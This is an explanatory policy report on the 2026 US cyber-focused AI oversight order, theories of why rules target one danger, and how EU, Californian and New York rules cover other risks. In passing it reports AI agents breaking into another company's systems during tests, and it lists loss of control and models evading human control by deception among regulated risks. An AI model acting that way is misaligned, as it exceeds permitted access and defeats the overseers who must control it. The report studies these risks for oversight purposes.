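# Why AI oversight fixes on one kind of risk, and what that leaves out

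## What an oversight trigger is, and how the American one came to measure hacking

An oversight trigger is a condition that subjects an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or the company that develops it, to a rule or an extra safeguard. Governments put triggers into laws and orders, and AI laboratories put them into their own published policies. Both use triggers to pick out the few new models that need close inspection. Inspection takes specialists and time, developers release new models every few weeks, and most of these are probably no more dangerous than the models people already use.

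Every trigger needs something to measure and a threshold, the level at which the trigger takes effect. The alcohol limit for drivers is one example. Legislators care about the chance that a driver will crash, but police cannot measure that at the roadside. They can measure alcohol, and the chance of a crash rises with the amount in the driver's blood, so most US states set the limit at 0.08 percent. Alcohol is sometimes a poor proxy for the danger, because a driver who has not slept for two days can be dangerous and still pass a breath test.

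A risk domain is a kind of danger that people treat as a unit, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control (an AI system acting against the wishes of the people who run it). In this report, a single-domain trigger measures ability in only one risk domain, much as a breath test measures only alcohol. The measurement is usually an evaluation, a test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, testers might ask a model to break into a practice network and count how often it succeeds.

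A model that does well on a test may not be dangerous in practice, so researchers also try to measure uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other available help. Suppose 10 in 100 novices could finish a dangerous laboratory procedure with a search engine, and 15 in 100 could finish it with the model. The uplift would be five percentage points. Developers limit harm from a model through safeguards, such as training it to refuse some requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, or restricting who gets access.

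### How a trigger goes wrong

A trigger can miss a dangerous model or catch a harmless one. The first error puts the public at risk, while the second delays the developer and keeps customers from using a good product. Lowering the threshold lets fewer dangerous models through but holds up more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. To reduce both errors at once, the people writing the rule need a better measure.

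This is a particular problem for single-domain triggers. A hacking test would miss a model that is mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone grow a pathogen, unless the threshold were so low that nearly every model crossed it. Such models may be rare, because a model that is good at one dangerous thing may nearly always be good at the others. Most of the case for or against single-domain triggers depends on whether that is true, which is an empirical question.

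A trigger can also apply to the right model too late. Developers often use a new model internally well before they release it, and a trigger tied to release does not address harm in that period. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, called this internal use a blind spot in many earlier governance proposals. The issue had become pressing that summer, after AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems during tests that involved an unreleased model.

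### Three questions that people run together

An oversight rule determines which models it covers, which dangers testers look for in those models, and what the developer must then do. These can be decided separately. A government could select models by their hacking scores and also test them for help with biological weapons, or select them by overall ability and test only for hacking. In either case, it could require a long list of safeguards or nothing at all.

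Someone who complains that a rule "only looks at cyber" may mean that it covers the wrong models, or that it covers the right models but the testers look for too little. The first problem requires a new trigger, and the second requires more tests.

### From Claude Mythos to the order

The American trigger grew out of one model, Claude Mythos, announced in April 2026 by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbot. Mythos could exploit security holes in major operating systems and applications without human help, and Anthropic released it only to a small group of technology companies and banks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, soon called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model, as O'Brien (2026) recounted in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*.

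The administration had until then shown little interest in AI safety rules. President Trump had rescinded Joe Biden's AI order on the day he returned to office. Now officials were considering several kinds of testing. The Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cyber policy, met technology companies and trade groups around the end of April. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports that the office also discussed having the Pentagon test models used by federal, state and local governments. In early May the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the agreements as a sharp change of course.

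Worry about hacking drove most of this, but there were other worries. Gizmodo reported that when the White House curbed the Commerce Department's AI testing unit in June, concern was growing that models such as Mythos could help people develop biological weapons as well as carry out cyberattacks.

Trump was due to sign an AI security order on May 21 but called the event off, telling reporters he did not want to "get in the way of" America's lead over China. He signed a version on June 2 without a ceremony. The signed version allows the government 30 days to examine a model before release. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90, according to an analysis by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

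The White House explained the narrow scope in a social media post that O'Brien quoted. It said the order would let laboratories share "cutting-edge cyber models" so that the government could secure critical infrastructure and its own systems. "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models," it added, because that would chill free speech and innovation. In the terms used above, the White House was worried about catching harmless models.

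A hacking test makes sense for the purpose in that post. Most of Executive Order 14409 concerns cyber defence. Section 2 directs agencies to work on hardening federal networks, getting security tools to organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks, and a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate the repair of software flaws. Section 4 concerns the prosecution of computer crime. If the aim is to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers get the same model, officials need to know which models are good at finding them. The same test becomes a problem when it has to serve as the government's main filter for dangerous AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, described the order as part of a shift from the broader safety concerns of the Biden order toward security.

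### Section 3, step by step

The trigger is in section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as printed in the Federal Register. It gave the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) and Homeland Security 60 days to build a test and a voluntary framework. The Department of War acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service, and Homeland Security acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

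Section 3(a) of the order requires the departments to develop and maintain a "classified benchmarking process" for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not define advanced cyber capabilities. Wilson Sonsini's lawyers expected the definition to come out of the classified process, and noted that developers will see the assessments only "as appropriate".

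Developers cannot opt out of this part, as Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out on the day of the signing. But the order gives the NSA no way to get an unreleased model from a developer that declines to hand it over. Without the developer's help, the agency can presumably test only models it can already access.

The director of the NSA makes the designation in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of the cybersecurity agency and others from the Department of War. The Commerce Department, whose standards institute had run the earlier testing agreements, has a consulting role in designing the process but no named role in the designation.

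The drafting is loose here. On a strict reading, the director determines only where the threshold lies. Wilson Sonsini and the Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), both take the power to extend to individual models, so that one official both sets the standard and applies it. The Federation objected that nobody outside the process could then catch a mistake, and proposed that federally funded research centres do the assessing. O'Brien reported that Juan Londoño of the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute feared the government might "weaponize" the designation against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic. A secret threshold makes either problem hard to detect. A developer has little basis for contesting the designation of a harmless model, and the public cannot tell when a dangerous model has escaped designation.

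**Access.** Under the voluntary framework in Section 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", under conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. Public release comes after that, with no set interval, although press accounts usually describe the 30 days as coming before public release.

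The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The stated purposes are secure innovation and stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure, and the order contains no criteria for who qualifies.

Section 3(c) rules out reading Section 3 as authority to require a licence, preclearance or permit to develop or release a model. Wilson Sonsini's lawyers noted that the clause does not affect export controls. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls in a way that took two Anthropic models off the market. The Center for American Progress argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that after this no developer could treat the framework as truly voluntary. That seems a fair reading of the incentives, though the legal text still allows a company to stay out.

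The order covers models based on their hacking ability. It does not list the dangers officials should look for during the 30 days. The Congressional Research Service read the window as a time for probing "offensive and defensive cyber applications", which fits the rest of the order, but nothing in section 3 would prevent a tester from asking a model about pathogens. The order does not require a developer whose model does badly to add a safeguard or postpone the release.

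The Congressional Research Service also said the arrangement could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow, or if the review was too short to reveal the risk. A better threshold would help only with the narrow criteria.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official said on August 3 that the framework was complete and had met its deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The government classifies the threshold. The order does not classify the framework, but the official said that "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone. On August 4, White House staff went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. In Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), Chris McGuire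 of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "secret, voluntary rules" could not govern so important a technology.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people who heard about the meetings. They told reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers a model only if it is closed-source, performs at a "state-of-the-art" level and poses "national security risks". It defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk".

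If the account is right, the framework is narrower than the order because it leaves out open models, whose developers publish the files for anyone to download and run. Nolan noted that this excludes the Chinese models that worry Washington most. The framework may also be wider than the order, because "national security risks" could include biological weapons and "state-of-the-art" seems to refer to overall ability. The working trigger would then be less focused on hacking than the one Trump signed. However, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the tests as assessments of offensive cyber capability. The order's wording supports that description, and two undefined phrases relayed by anonymous sources are weak evidence that officials test for anything else.

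Axios' sources added that officials had encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, and that employees would have limited access to a model while the government examined it. Submitting a model that late makes it more likely that problems will be caught late. The access limits would restrict internal use for a month, after employees may have already been using the model for much longer.

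DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that a top NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" models, but its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. Wider access would reduce the number of models that go untested because their developers stay away, but it would not by itself change what the NSA tests for.

Attempts to get the text have mostly failed. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four agencies on September 1 under the Freedom of Information Act. Its *Complaint* (2026) requested the framework, the names of its participants, and the criteria for giving or withholding access, but not the classified benchmarks. More than two dozen groups from the left and right also called for the framework's publication, according to Semafor. The administration agreed in September to a narrower request and then declined to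 produce the key documents, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the refusal letter of October 30 and its index of 30 withheld records. One record is a seven-page document, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The government's grounds for withholding it include the exemption for national security secrets, which by law protects only properly classified information. That is hard to reconcile with what the White House official implied in August, unless someone has since classified the document or parts of it repeat the secret threshold.

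Another 28 records, dated June 25 to September 17, are messages to AI laboratories identifying partners cleared for early access to "a covered model". So officials were evidently treating at least one model as covered more than a month before the framework was finished. The index does not name the model or the companies, and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds. No public text had been found by early December 2026, so outsiders could not check what the threshold was, who the trusted partners were, or whether the seven pages called for tests of anything besides hacking.

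## Theories of why rules settle on one danger

Researchers have several explanations for why a rule might address only one of the many possible dangers from AI. A shocking event may draw attention to one danger, or public worry about it may lead to more worry. Agencies may notice the problem they already know how to handle, and officials may prefer to address what they can measure. More than one of these explanations can be true, and the cyber order is a single case, so it can be evidence against one explanation but cannot prove another.

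### A shock sets the agenda

Political scientists use the term focusing event for a sudden event that pushes a problem up the political agenda. Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to explain why some disasters change policy. A later overview, *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, describes how a rare, harmful event reveals present or future harm and mobilises people who think existing policy has failed. For a while, lawmakers will discuss changes they would otherwise have ignored. The idea goes back to John Kingdon's account of policymaking, in which problems, proposals and political will develop separately and a law becomes possible when they come together.

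If focusing events explain single-domain rules, a rule should come soon after an event and address the harm it exposed, while dangers that have not had an event of their own should get little attention. The cyber order fits this well. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and Trump signed the order in June. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, traces the order to Mythos. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio argues in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that policymakers often respond to AI risk only after a single release, demonstration or failed safeguard surprises them, and it expects the same to happen with biology.

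Mythos is an odd focusing event because there had been no disaster. A company announced what its model could do and restricted access to it. Mythos counts as a focusing event only if the term includes events that reveal a future harm.

The theory also has trouble explaining the narrow scope, because a shock can prompt a rule without determining how broad the rule will be. According to CSIS, after the Mythos announcement Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, floated licensing AI models roughly as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Such a scheme would presumably have covered more than hacking. After the thalidomide disaster of the early 1960s, in which one drug caused birth defects, Congress passed a law requiring the manufacturers of all new drugs to prove that their drugs worked.

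### Worry that feeds on itself

People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of an example, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how this habit combines with two social processes to form an availability cascade. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a risk adopt what others seem to believe. In a reputational cascade, people repeat the common view to win approval or avoid criticism, whatever they privately think. Each person who speaks up makes the danger easier to recall and the belief more plausible, which draws in more people.

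Joining an informational cascade can be rational. Suppose a bank's chief executive knows little about AI, and the Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chair call an urgent meeting about one model, as they did in April. The executive has good reason to conclude that the danger is serious and might order a review. Executives at other banks may hear of the review and become more worried, although nobody has learned anything new about the model.

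People can also start cascades on purpose. Kuran and Sunstein call such people availability entrepreneurs and say their motives can be any mix of selfish and altruistic. Anthropic partly fits the description, since it publicised what Mythos could do and had both safety and commercial reasons to do so. Kuran and Sunstein think such campaigns often help by forcing governments to face neglected problems, but they worry about cases in which public fear far exceeds the risk, such as the scare over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples.

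If a harmful cascade had shaped the cyber order, it should have silenced dissenters and pushed worry beyond the evidence. There is little sign of either. Opposition from technology executives helped stop the May signing, and the review window shrank from 90 days to 30. The worry also wasn't limited to one model, because OpenAI soon previewed GPT-5.5 Cyber, which CSIS described as having similar capabilities. A smaller cascade among officials and bankers remains possible, and Kuran and Sunstein allow for local ones. But detecting it would require knowing what those people privately believed, and little about that is public.

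### Agencies and their mandates

Officials tend to treat a new problem as a version of the one their agency already handles. Students of bureaucracy sum this up as "where you stand depends on where you sit". An agency hires specialists in its own field, builds tests for that field, and asks for money to expand that work. If its staff have to screen AI models, they will probably start with the danger they know.

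The order gave the decision on covered models to the director of the NSA, whose staff spy on foreign networks and help to protect American ones, so one would expect a hacking test from them. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray called the choice of an intelligence agency for this role, instead of a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), significant. Analysts at CSIS saw signs of a contest within the administration over who would lead. The Treasury got the clearinghouse for software flaws, although most of the government's cyber expertise is elsewhere. The analysts attributed the Treasury's role to concern about banks and to Bessent's early personal involvement.

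Whether a civilian agency would have chosen a different trigger depends on the agency. The Department of Health and Human Services deals with infectious disease, so under this theory it would have written a biological test, just as narrow as the NSA's. NIST is a measurement agency and isn't responsible for any single danger. Its AI centre's testing agreements with developers already covered national security risks, a broader category than hacking. NIST therefore seems more likely to have chosen a wider trigger, though it might still have left out harms that nobody regards as a national security matter.

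The theory may also get cause and effect backwards. The White House may have picked the NSA because it had already decided that hacking was the problem, in which case the agency's mandate would explain little about the order's scope. The published drafting history does not show which came first. According to CSIS, a leaked earlier draft differed from the final order mainly in the length of the review window. A better test would come if the White House put the NSA in charge again after a biological shock. If the NSA still built a hacking test, that would be strong evidence for the theory.

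### What officials can measure

Hacking is easier to measure than most other dangers. A tester who asks a model to break into a practice network can see whether it got in. Biological danger is harder to measure, as SecureBio explains, because a person still has to acquire materials, find equipment and carry out the laboratory work. The danger therefore depends on how much the model helps that person, which is a matter of degree with no single clear line.

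SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index combines several tests, on tasks such as solving laboratory problems and writing code for laboratory machines, into one score. Scores have risen over successive generations of models, but some newer models score below older ones from the same family because their safeguards make them refuse risky questions. A low score can therefore reflect either limited capability or refusals. A government that based its threshold on such a score could miss a capable model whose safeguards are easy to get around.

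If this account is right, rules will begin with hacking, and biology will get its own trigger only after testers agree on what counts as dangerous. The order's reliance on a "benchmarking process" fits this account. But a preference for easy measurement would not by itself lead officials to a single danger. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is probably the easiest thing to measure about it, and a compute threshold applies whatever the danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives compute and the number of users as examples of what a threshold can measure, and officials who only wanted an easy measure could have used either.

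If the surprise of April 2026 had been a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the theories would predict different rules. The focusing-event and cascade theories both predict a biological trigger. The measurement theory suggests that officials would have struggled to write one and might have used compute instead. The mandate theory predicts a biological test from a health agency and perhaps a hacking test from the NSA.

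Mythos explains the timing of the actual order, and the NSA's expertise and the relative ease of testing for hacking help explain its form. A simpler explanation is that officials mainly wanted software flaws fixed. The theories are more useful for explaining why officials did not add tests for other dangers.

### Rewarding one task out of several

A narrow rule can also affect how people handle the dangers it leaves out. The standard model is from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In it, a principal, who wants work done, hires an agent to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. The paper opens with a dispute over tying teachers' pay to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

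In the two-task version, the agent chooses efforts t₁ and t₂ at a personal cost C(t₁, t₂), and the principal receives a benefit B(t₁, t₂). The principal sees only a noisy signal of the first task, x = t₁ + ε, and pays a wage of αx + β. The problem is to choose α, the reward for measured performance. When the agent puts some effort into both tasks, the best α is a fraction with this numerator:

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

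The denominator matters less here. It grows when the signal is noisier or the agent is more averse to risk, which makes the reward smaller. In the numerator, B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ is how much the cost of further work on one task rises with extra work on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the cost of further work on the unmeasured task rises as the agent does more of it.

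If the two tasks compete for the agent's time, C₁₂ is positive. The principal should then reward the measured task less, and sometimes not at all, because a strong reward would pull effort away from the other task. If the tasks support each other, C₁₂ is negative and the principal should reward the measured task more.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider an extreme case in which a homeowner can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time but not whether the contractor is careful. The job is worthless without care. Any bonus for punctuality leads the contractor to put all effort into speed, so the homeowner does best to pay a flat fee. This result assumes that people will do a fair amount of work without a bonus.

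An AI laboratory is in a loosely similar position if the government examines only its cyber work. The order pays no bonus, so the reward would be something like a smoother release or better relations with officials. A developer might even want a low hacking score, to avoid designation. It is also unclear whether cyber work takes away from biology work. Both need computing power and time in the few weeks before release, but they can share tools for checking who users are or spotting suspicious requests. If the shared tools matter more than the competition for resources, a cyber rule could also improve protection against biological misuse.

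### An illustration with 100 staff-days

The numbers in this example are invented, and it assumes that the two kinds of work compete completely. A laboratory has 100 staff-days to divide between cyber and biology safety work. The harm it averts, in arbitrary units, is

10√(cyber days) + 20√(biology days)

The square roots mean that each extra day on a task helps less than the day before. The best split is 20 days on cyber and 80 on biology, because the last day spent on each then averts the same amount of harm. The total harm averted is 223.6.

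Now suppose a rule makes cyber results count four times as much to the laboratory. Its managers act as if the first term were 40√(cyber days), and they choose 80 days of cyber and 20 of biology. The harm averted falls by a fifth, to 178.9. Spending all 100 days on biology would have averted more harm, 200.

A rule may also lead the laboratory to spend more days on safety overall. If the laboratory keeps the same proportions, the total recovers once the budget reaches about 156 days.

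| | Cyber days | Biology days | Harm averted, cyber | Harm averted, biology | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best split | 20 | 80 | 44.7 | 178.9 | 223.6 |
| Rule, same budget | 80 | 20 | 89.4 | 89.4 | 178.9 |
| Rule, larger budget | 125 | 31 | 111.8 | 111.8 | 223.6 |

The first and last rows have the same total, but in the last row biology gets only 31 days, and the harm averted from biology is more than a third lower. Biology would get its 80 days back only once the budget reached 400. Anyone who thinks biological disasters are harder to recover from has reason to object to that trade.

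The result depends heavily on how strong the incentive is. If the rule made cyber results count only twice as much, the laboratory would split its time evenly and avert 212.1, about 5 percent less than the best split would. A distortion this mild could easily be worth accepting in exchange for a modest increase in the budget.

### Waiting times in English hospitals

English health care provides evidence of both effects. From 2001, the government rated National Health Service organisations from zero to three stars each year, based largely on waiting-time targets. Managers whose organisations missed key targets were publicly shamed and could lose their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examined the results.

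The measured numbers improved quickly. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent in the second quarter of 2004. The rest of the United Kingdom had no star ratings, and waits for planned admissions were longer there. At the end of March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than 12 months, compared with 10 percent in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, found a similar pattern for ambulances. All four countries had a target of reaching 75 percent of the most urgent calls within eight minutes, and only England met it.

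Some of the improvement was not real. For 2004–05, the official figures showed 96 percent of emergency patients leaving within four hours, but only 77 percent of patients surveyed said they had. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of arrival. *Space, place and (waiting) time*, a later assessment, notes that waits fell with little increase in overall hospital activity, because hospitals treated the people who had waited longest ahead of others with more urgent needs.

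The closest match to the multitask model comes from eye care at one large hospital. The target covered waits for new patients' appointments but not for follow-ups. The hospital met it by cancelling and delaying follow-ups, and as a result 25 patients lost their vision over two years. Bevan and Hood thought the true number was probably higher. They could not say how far such losses offset the gains across the health service, because nobody had systematically audited the figures.

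Bevan and Hamblin argue that performance measurement changes behaviour mainly when it threatens reputations. To threaten reputations, the results need to be public, easy to understand, ranked and regularly updated. They cite an experiment with 24 Wisconsin hospitals, in which those whose results were made public made greater efforts to improve than those whose managers received the results privately.

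The cyber order keeps its benchmarks classified and carries no formal penalty. Judging by the hospital evidence, it should change laboratories' behaviour less than star ratings changed hospitals', unless officials add private pressure. Publishing the scores would probably lead to more work on cyber safety, but would also increase the risk that laboratories neglect everything else.

### The case for a narrow start

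A rule about one danger is easier to write and apply than a broad one. Testers can agree that a model broke into a network, and developers can see what the rule is about. A vague phrase such as "national security risks" gives officials more room to treat companies differently. The order loses some of this advantage because its threshold is secret.

A narrow rule is also easier to adopt. The technology industry and some people in the White House resisted Hassett's licensing idea, and even a voluntary order about hacking barely survived. Covering more dangers would have given people more reasons to object, and the realistic alternative to a narrow order in June 2026 may have been no order.

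Expertise also matters, because the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency already employ people who understand computer attacks and could begin work in weeks. This kind of specialisation has some theoretical support. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that strong rewards for the first worker do not distort the second's work. A cyber trigger at the NSA could work well alongside a separate biological programme at another agency, but the laboratories would also have to keep the two kinds of work separate. In the staff-days example, protecting the 80 biology days from the rule would remove all of the loss.

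Finally, a government can broaden the scope of an existing institution. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) described the order as "scaffolding" for a workable system but criticised it for not making participation mandatory. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray thought the review window and the arrangements for trusted partners could become standards that companies feel obliged to meet, depending on how agencies filled in the details. Officials who have learned to handle unreleased models securely could use the same procedures to test for other dangers.

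The strength of this argument depends on how easily the rule can change. Bommasani and colleagues warned that early choices in AI policy can constrain later ones, and advised governments to plan for replacing a metric as well as updating its threshold. The order lets agencies update the threshold as models improve, but they would need a new order to designate a model for its biological abilities.

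## What the legal texts cover

A model that is dangerous only in biology can fall outside Executive Order 14409, but its developer may still have duties under other rules. Four other sets of rules written since 2023 single out the most advanced models: an earlier American order, the European Union's AI Act, and laws in California and New York. All four identify these models at least partly by their training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

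Only the European and Californian rules bind developers today. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, and President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment replacing its text in March 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

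| Rule | What triggers coverage | Dangers to assess | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US, revoked) | More than 10²⁶ operations in training, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data (interim figures) | Developers had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing events and self-replication | From planned training onward, with or without a release |
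| Executive Order 14409 (US, voluntary for developers) | Hacking ability above a classified threshold | None listed beyond the hacking test | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners; no duty during training or internal use |
| EU AI Act, with its voluntary Code of Practice | High-impact capabilities, with a presumption above 10²⁵ FLOP, or a Commission decision | Act: systemic risks. Code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; other systemic risks the developer identifies | Lighter tests during development, a full assessment before the model goes on the market, monitoring afterwards; reaches some internal use |
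| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning; most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Catastrophic risks from CBRN weapons, from cyberattacks and serious crimes without human oversight, and from models evading control | Published summary by the time of release; summaries on internal use about every three months |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Same figures as California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California | Same as California, plus a disclosure statement before a large developer develops or operates a model |

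### A chatbot and a DNA model

Suppose a company with large revenues trains a chatbot using 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The chatbot is mediocre at hacking but can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus. The company knows from the compute alone that the European and Californian rules apply, before anyone has tested the model. In California, the company must then follow its own published policy for assessing whether the model could give expert-level help with a biological weapon, and publish a summary of the results. If it has signed the European Code of Practice, it must also assess biological risk under that code. A general trigger such as compute can therefore impose duties to assess specific risks, without legislators having to guess which danger a particular model will pose.

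Under Executive Order 14409, the formal process ends if the chatbot's hacking score falls below the secret threshold. An official who noticed the virus problem could warn colleagues, but no clause would let the director of the NSA designate the model on that basis.

General triggers can also miss specialised models. Suppose a university spin-off trains a small model on DNA sequences, using 5 × 10²³ FLOP, and the model turns out to be good at redesigning viruses. That training run used a twentieth of the compute the EU's presumption requires and a two-hundredth of California's threshold. The model probably wouldn't count as general-purpose in the EU either, and California's definition covers only models trained on broad data and designed for general output.

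Executive Order 14110 would have covered the DNA model. Section 4.2(b), as printed in the Federal Register (2023), set a separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, at a thousandth of the general one. The order, since revoked, was the only one of the five rules with a trigger specific to biology. Its drafting was awkward, because its definition of the models of concern required broad training data and at least tens of billions of parameters, which a DNA model might lack. But the interim reporting rule applied to "any model" above either threshold, so the DNA model's developer would still have had to report until the Commerce Department wrote permanent conditions.

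Under *Article 51*, the European Commission can also designate a general-purpose model that falls below the EU's compute threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The Commission can also change the threshold, which the amendments of July 2026 left at 10²⁵. California's law gives officials no comparable power to designate a single model. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year from 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

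A developer can also improve a model's results after training by letting it compute for longer on each problem. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that neither the EU's threshold nor Biden's counted this extra compute. The European Code goes slightly further by listing it among the measures a developer can use to schedule interim tests.

California's revenue test creates a different gap. A company with $100 million in revenue that trains a model above 10²⁶ must report serious incidents and publish some basic facts, such as the model's languages and intended uses, but it does not have to publish a risk assessment. In its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

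### The dangers on each list

Biden's order defined dangerous models by their ability to help non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, to enable powerful cyberattacks, or to evade human control through deception. The order gave these as examples, so officials could have added others. Its interim reporting list left out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and added the use of software to influence "real or virtual events".

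The reporting requirement also covered only tests that a company had already run. A developer that had never tested for biological weapons had no results to report, at least until NIST issued its guidance on testing. A model could therefore cross a general threshold without anyone testing it for a particular danger.

The EU's list is the widest. The Act defines systemic risk as risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread at scale (the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the definition). The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that deals with these risks, requires a developer always to assess the four dangers in the table. The developer must also consider many other risks, including harm to public mental health, discrimination, concentration of power and harm to animals. It can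 conclude that none of these other risks is systemic for its model, so the four fixed dangers probably matter most in practice.

For each of the four dangers, the Code requires a developer to set measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and usually to bring in outside evaluators. A developer can claim an exception, separately for each danger, if the model is about as safe as an earlier one. To claim it for biology, the developer has to show that the new model scores no higher than the old one on both biological tests and tests of general capability, apart from minor improvements that don't materially increase the risk.

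A new model with much better general scores therefore loses the exception for all four dangers, even if its biology scores haven't changed. The drafters evidently thought that a general improvement could make a model dangerous in ways that a domain test might miss. Executive Order 14409 has no such provision.

California defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed type. Helping with CBRN weapons counts if the model's help is expert-level, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

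A criminal gang could use a model to attack a chain of hospitals, approving each step. On a plain reading of California's law, this would not be a catastrophic risk, however many patients died, because humans supervised the attack. Yet a large part of the worry about Mythos was that it would give human hackers a much better tool. The law's opening findings mention AI-enabled hacking in general, and a court might use them to read the clause more broadly. As written, though, California's law and the federal order overlap less on hacking than their headings suggest.

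California's law also excludes harm from information that is already public in substantially similar form, much as a measure of uplift would. It does not list mass manipulation or discrimination, and it leaves out harm that builds up over thousands of small incidents.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines catastrophic risk in almost the same words. Both states leave developers to set their own capability thresholds. New York can penalize a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published policy, and up to $3 million for a later violation.

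### Models that stay inside the company

Biden's order required companies to tell the government about planned and ongoing training, who held a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and how the weights were protected. These requirements would have covered even a model that only the developer's staff ever used. Under the 2026 order, the 30-day window counts back from a release to trusted partners, so it does not apply to a model that a company keeps to itself.

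The EU's position is more complicated because many duties begin when a developer places a model on the market. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a company generally can't avoid these duties by using its best model only for its own research. The document cites Recital 97 of the Act, under which a model counts as placed on the market once the developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The recital exempts some purely internal uses, but not those of models with systemic risk.

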